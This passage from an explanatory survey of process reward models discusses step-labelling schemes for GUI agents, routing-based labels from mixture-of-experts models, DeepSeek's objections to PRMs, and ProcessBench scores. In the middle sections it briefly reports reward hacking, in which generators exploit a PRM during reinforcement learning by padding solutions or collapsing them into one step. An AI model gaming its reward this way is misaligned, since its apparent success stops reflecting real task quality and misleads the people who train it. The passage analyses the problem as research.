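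For software agents that operate a computer, the steps to label are actions such as clicks. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses two benchmarks that label these actions differently. In CUAStepBench, a person gives every action a yes-or-no label. CUARewardBench, which covers seven agents and ten categories of desktop software, marks only the key good and bad actions. If an agent opens the wrong menu, closes it and carries on, a CUAStepBench annotator must decide whether opening the menu was wrong, while a CUARewardBench annotator can leave it unmarked. Marking only key actions avoids many of the doubtful cases that PRM800K's neutral rating was meant to handle, but it gives no guidance on ordinary actions.

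Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, propose labels that can cover any subject because they don't assess correctness at all. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many internal subnetworks, called experts. The label for a step is high if the model concentrates its choice on those experts, particularly at the beginning of the step, and if this concentration varies little within the step:

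$$C_i = \tilde M_i + \tilde H_i - \tilde D_i$$

M is the average share of routing probability that goes to the chosen experts, H is the same average over the first tokens of the step, and D is the variation within the step. The method rescales each quantity using its lowest and highest values within a solution.

Deng and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels and compared it with PRMs trained on rollout labels and on labels from the earlier method, which measures how a step changes the expected answer. With each PRM, the generator rewrote its solution starting from the lowest-scoring step. The new PRM was best or tied for best in all 30 combinations of five generators and six benchmarks, which included programming, logic and instruction following. On average it beat the strongest alternative by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the generator.

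Because of the rescaling, every solution has a lowest-scoring step, even if it contains no errors. The labels therefore compare steps within one solution and can't show that a step is correct. They are enough for choosing where to start rewriting, but not for recognising flawless solutions, which ProcessBench requires. The team also validated the routing signal mainly against other PRMs' scores rather than human labels.

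### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

The company DeepSeek decided against PRMs when it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* says that it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. It says that labels from models may be unsatisfactory and that human labelling is difficult to scale. It also says that a generator will learn to exploit a PRM during reinforcement learning, and that retraining the PRM takes more resources. The paper acknowledges that PRMs are useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search.

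*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar experience. Its authors divided reasoning at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step markers. They took rewards from language-model judges, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal with any of three model sizes on either dataset. Rewards that seemed plausible were specific to one kind of task and differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference.

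The objection about defining steps is easier to answer. Google's OmegaPRM cut solutions at arbitrary points and still produced useful labels, and some PRMs score every token. A rollout label doesn't need a meaningful step, because one can estimate the chance of success from any position. But a judge or human annotator needs a statement that can be right or wrong.

How strong the objection about correctness is depends on the subject. In mathematics, Qwen's later PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered labels, did far better on ProcessBench than the four PRMs compared above, so automatic labels can work well there. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that DeepSeek's doubts were better founded for law, medicine and other fields where a judge model's labels are less reliable.

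The reinforcement learning failures described earlier, in which generators padded their solutions or put everything into one step, support DeepSeek's concern. However, Setlur and colleagues and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* both reported gains over outcome rewards alone, though neither study trained a model on DeepSeek's scale. Zhang and colleagues list how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question.

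Even in search, where DeepSeek accepts that PRMs have an advantage, the gain can be small. Using Qwen's largest PRM to choose the best of eight candidates at each step produced correct solutions 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the ORM was used to choose among eight complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the step with the highest correctness score is not necessarily the one most likely to lead to the correct answer, and that a value model may suit search better.

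DeepSeek instead rewarded final answers that a program could check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that no such check exists for many tasks, including creative writing and complex work by agents. Rollout labels don't work for these tasks either, since they also need a reference answer. Step labels would have to come from people, judges or signals inside the model, and the correctness of those labels is the hardest to determine.

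### ProcessBench scores in 2026

Published ProcessBench scores for dedicated PRMs have not risen steadily. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 78.3 in January 2025, and *GenPRM* reported 80.5 later that year by voting over eight judgements of each step. The PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, scored 65.8. Several other 2026 papers report scores between about 35 and 57 because they compare labelling methods on modest datasets instead of trying to build the strongest PRM.

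Small differences between scores from different papers mean little, because papers can report different scores for the same model. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scores 73.5 in Qwen's own report and 70.5 in the September 2026 paper.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted as a judge, did better than any of these PRMs. It scored 87.9 in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, and 82.4 on the Omni-MATH part alone. Far stronger models have come out since o1-mini's release in 2024, so a current judge could probably score well above 87.9. As scores approach 100, errors and disagreements in the benchmark's labels will account for more of the remaining gap, particularly for flawed solutions to the hardest problems.
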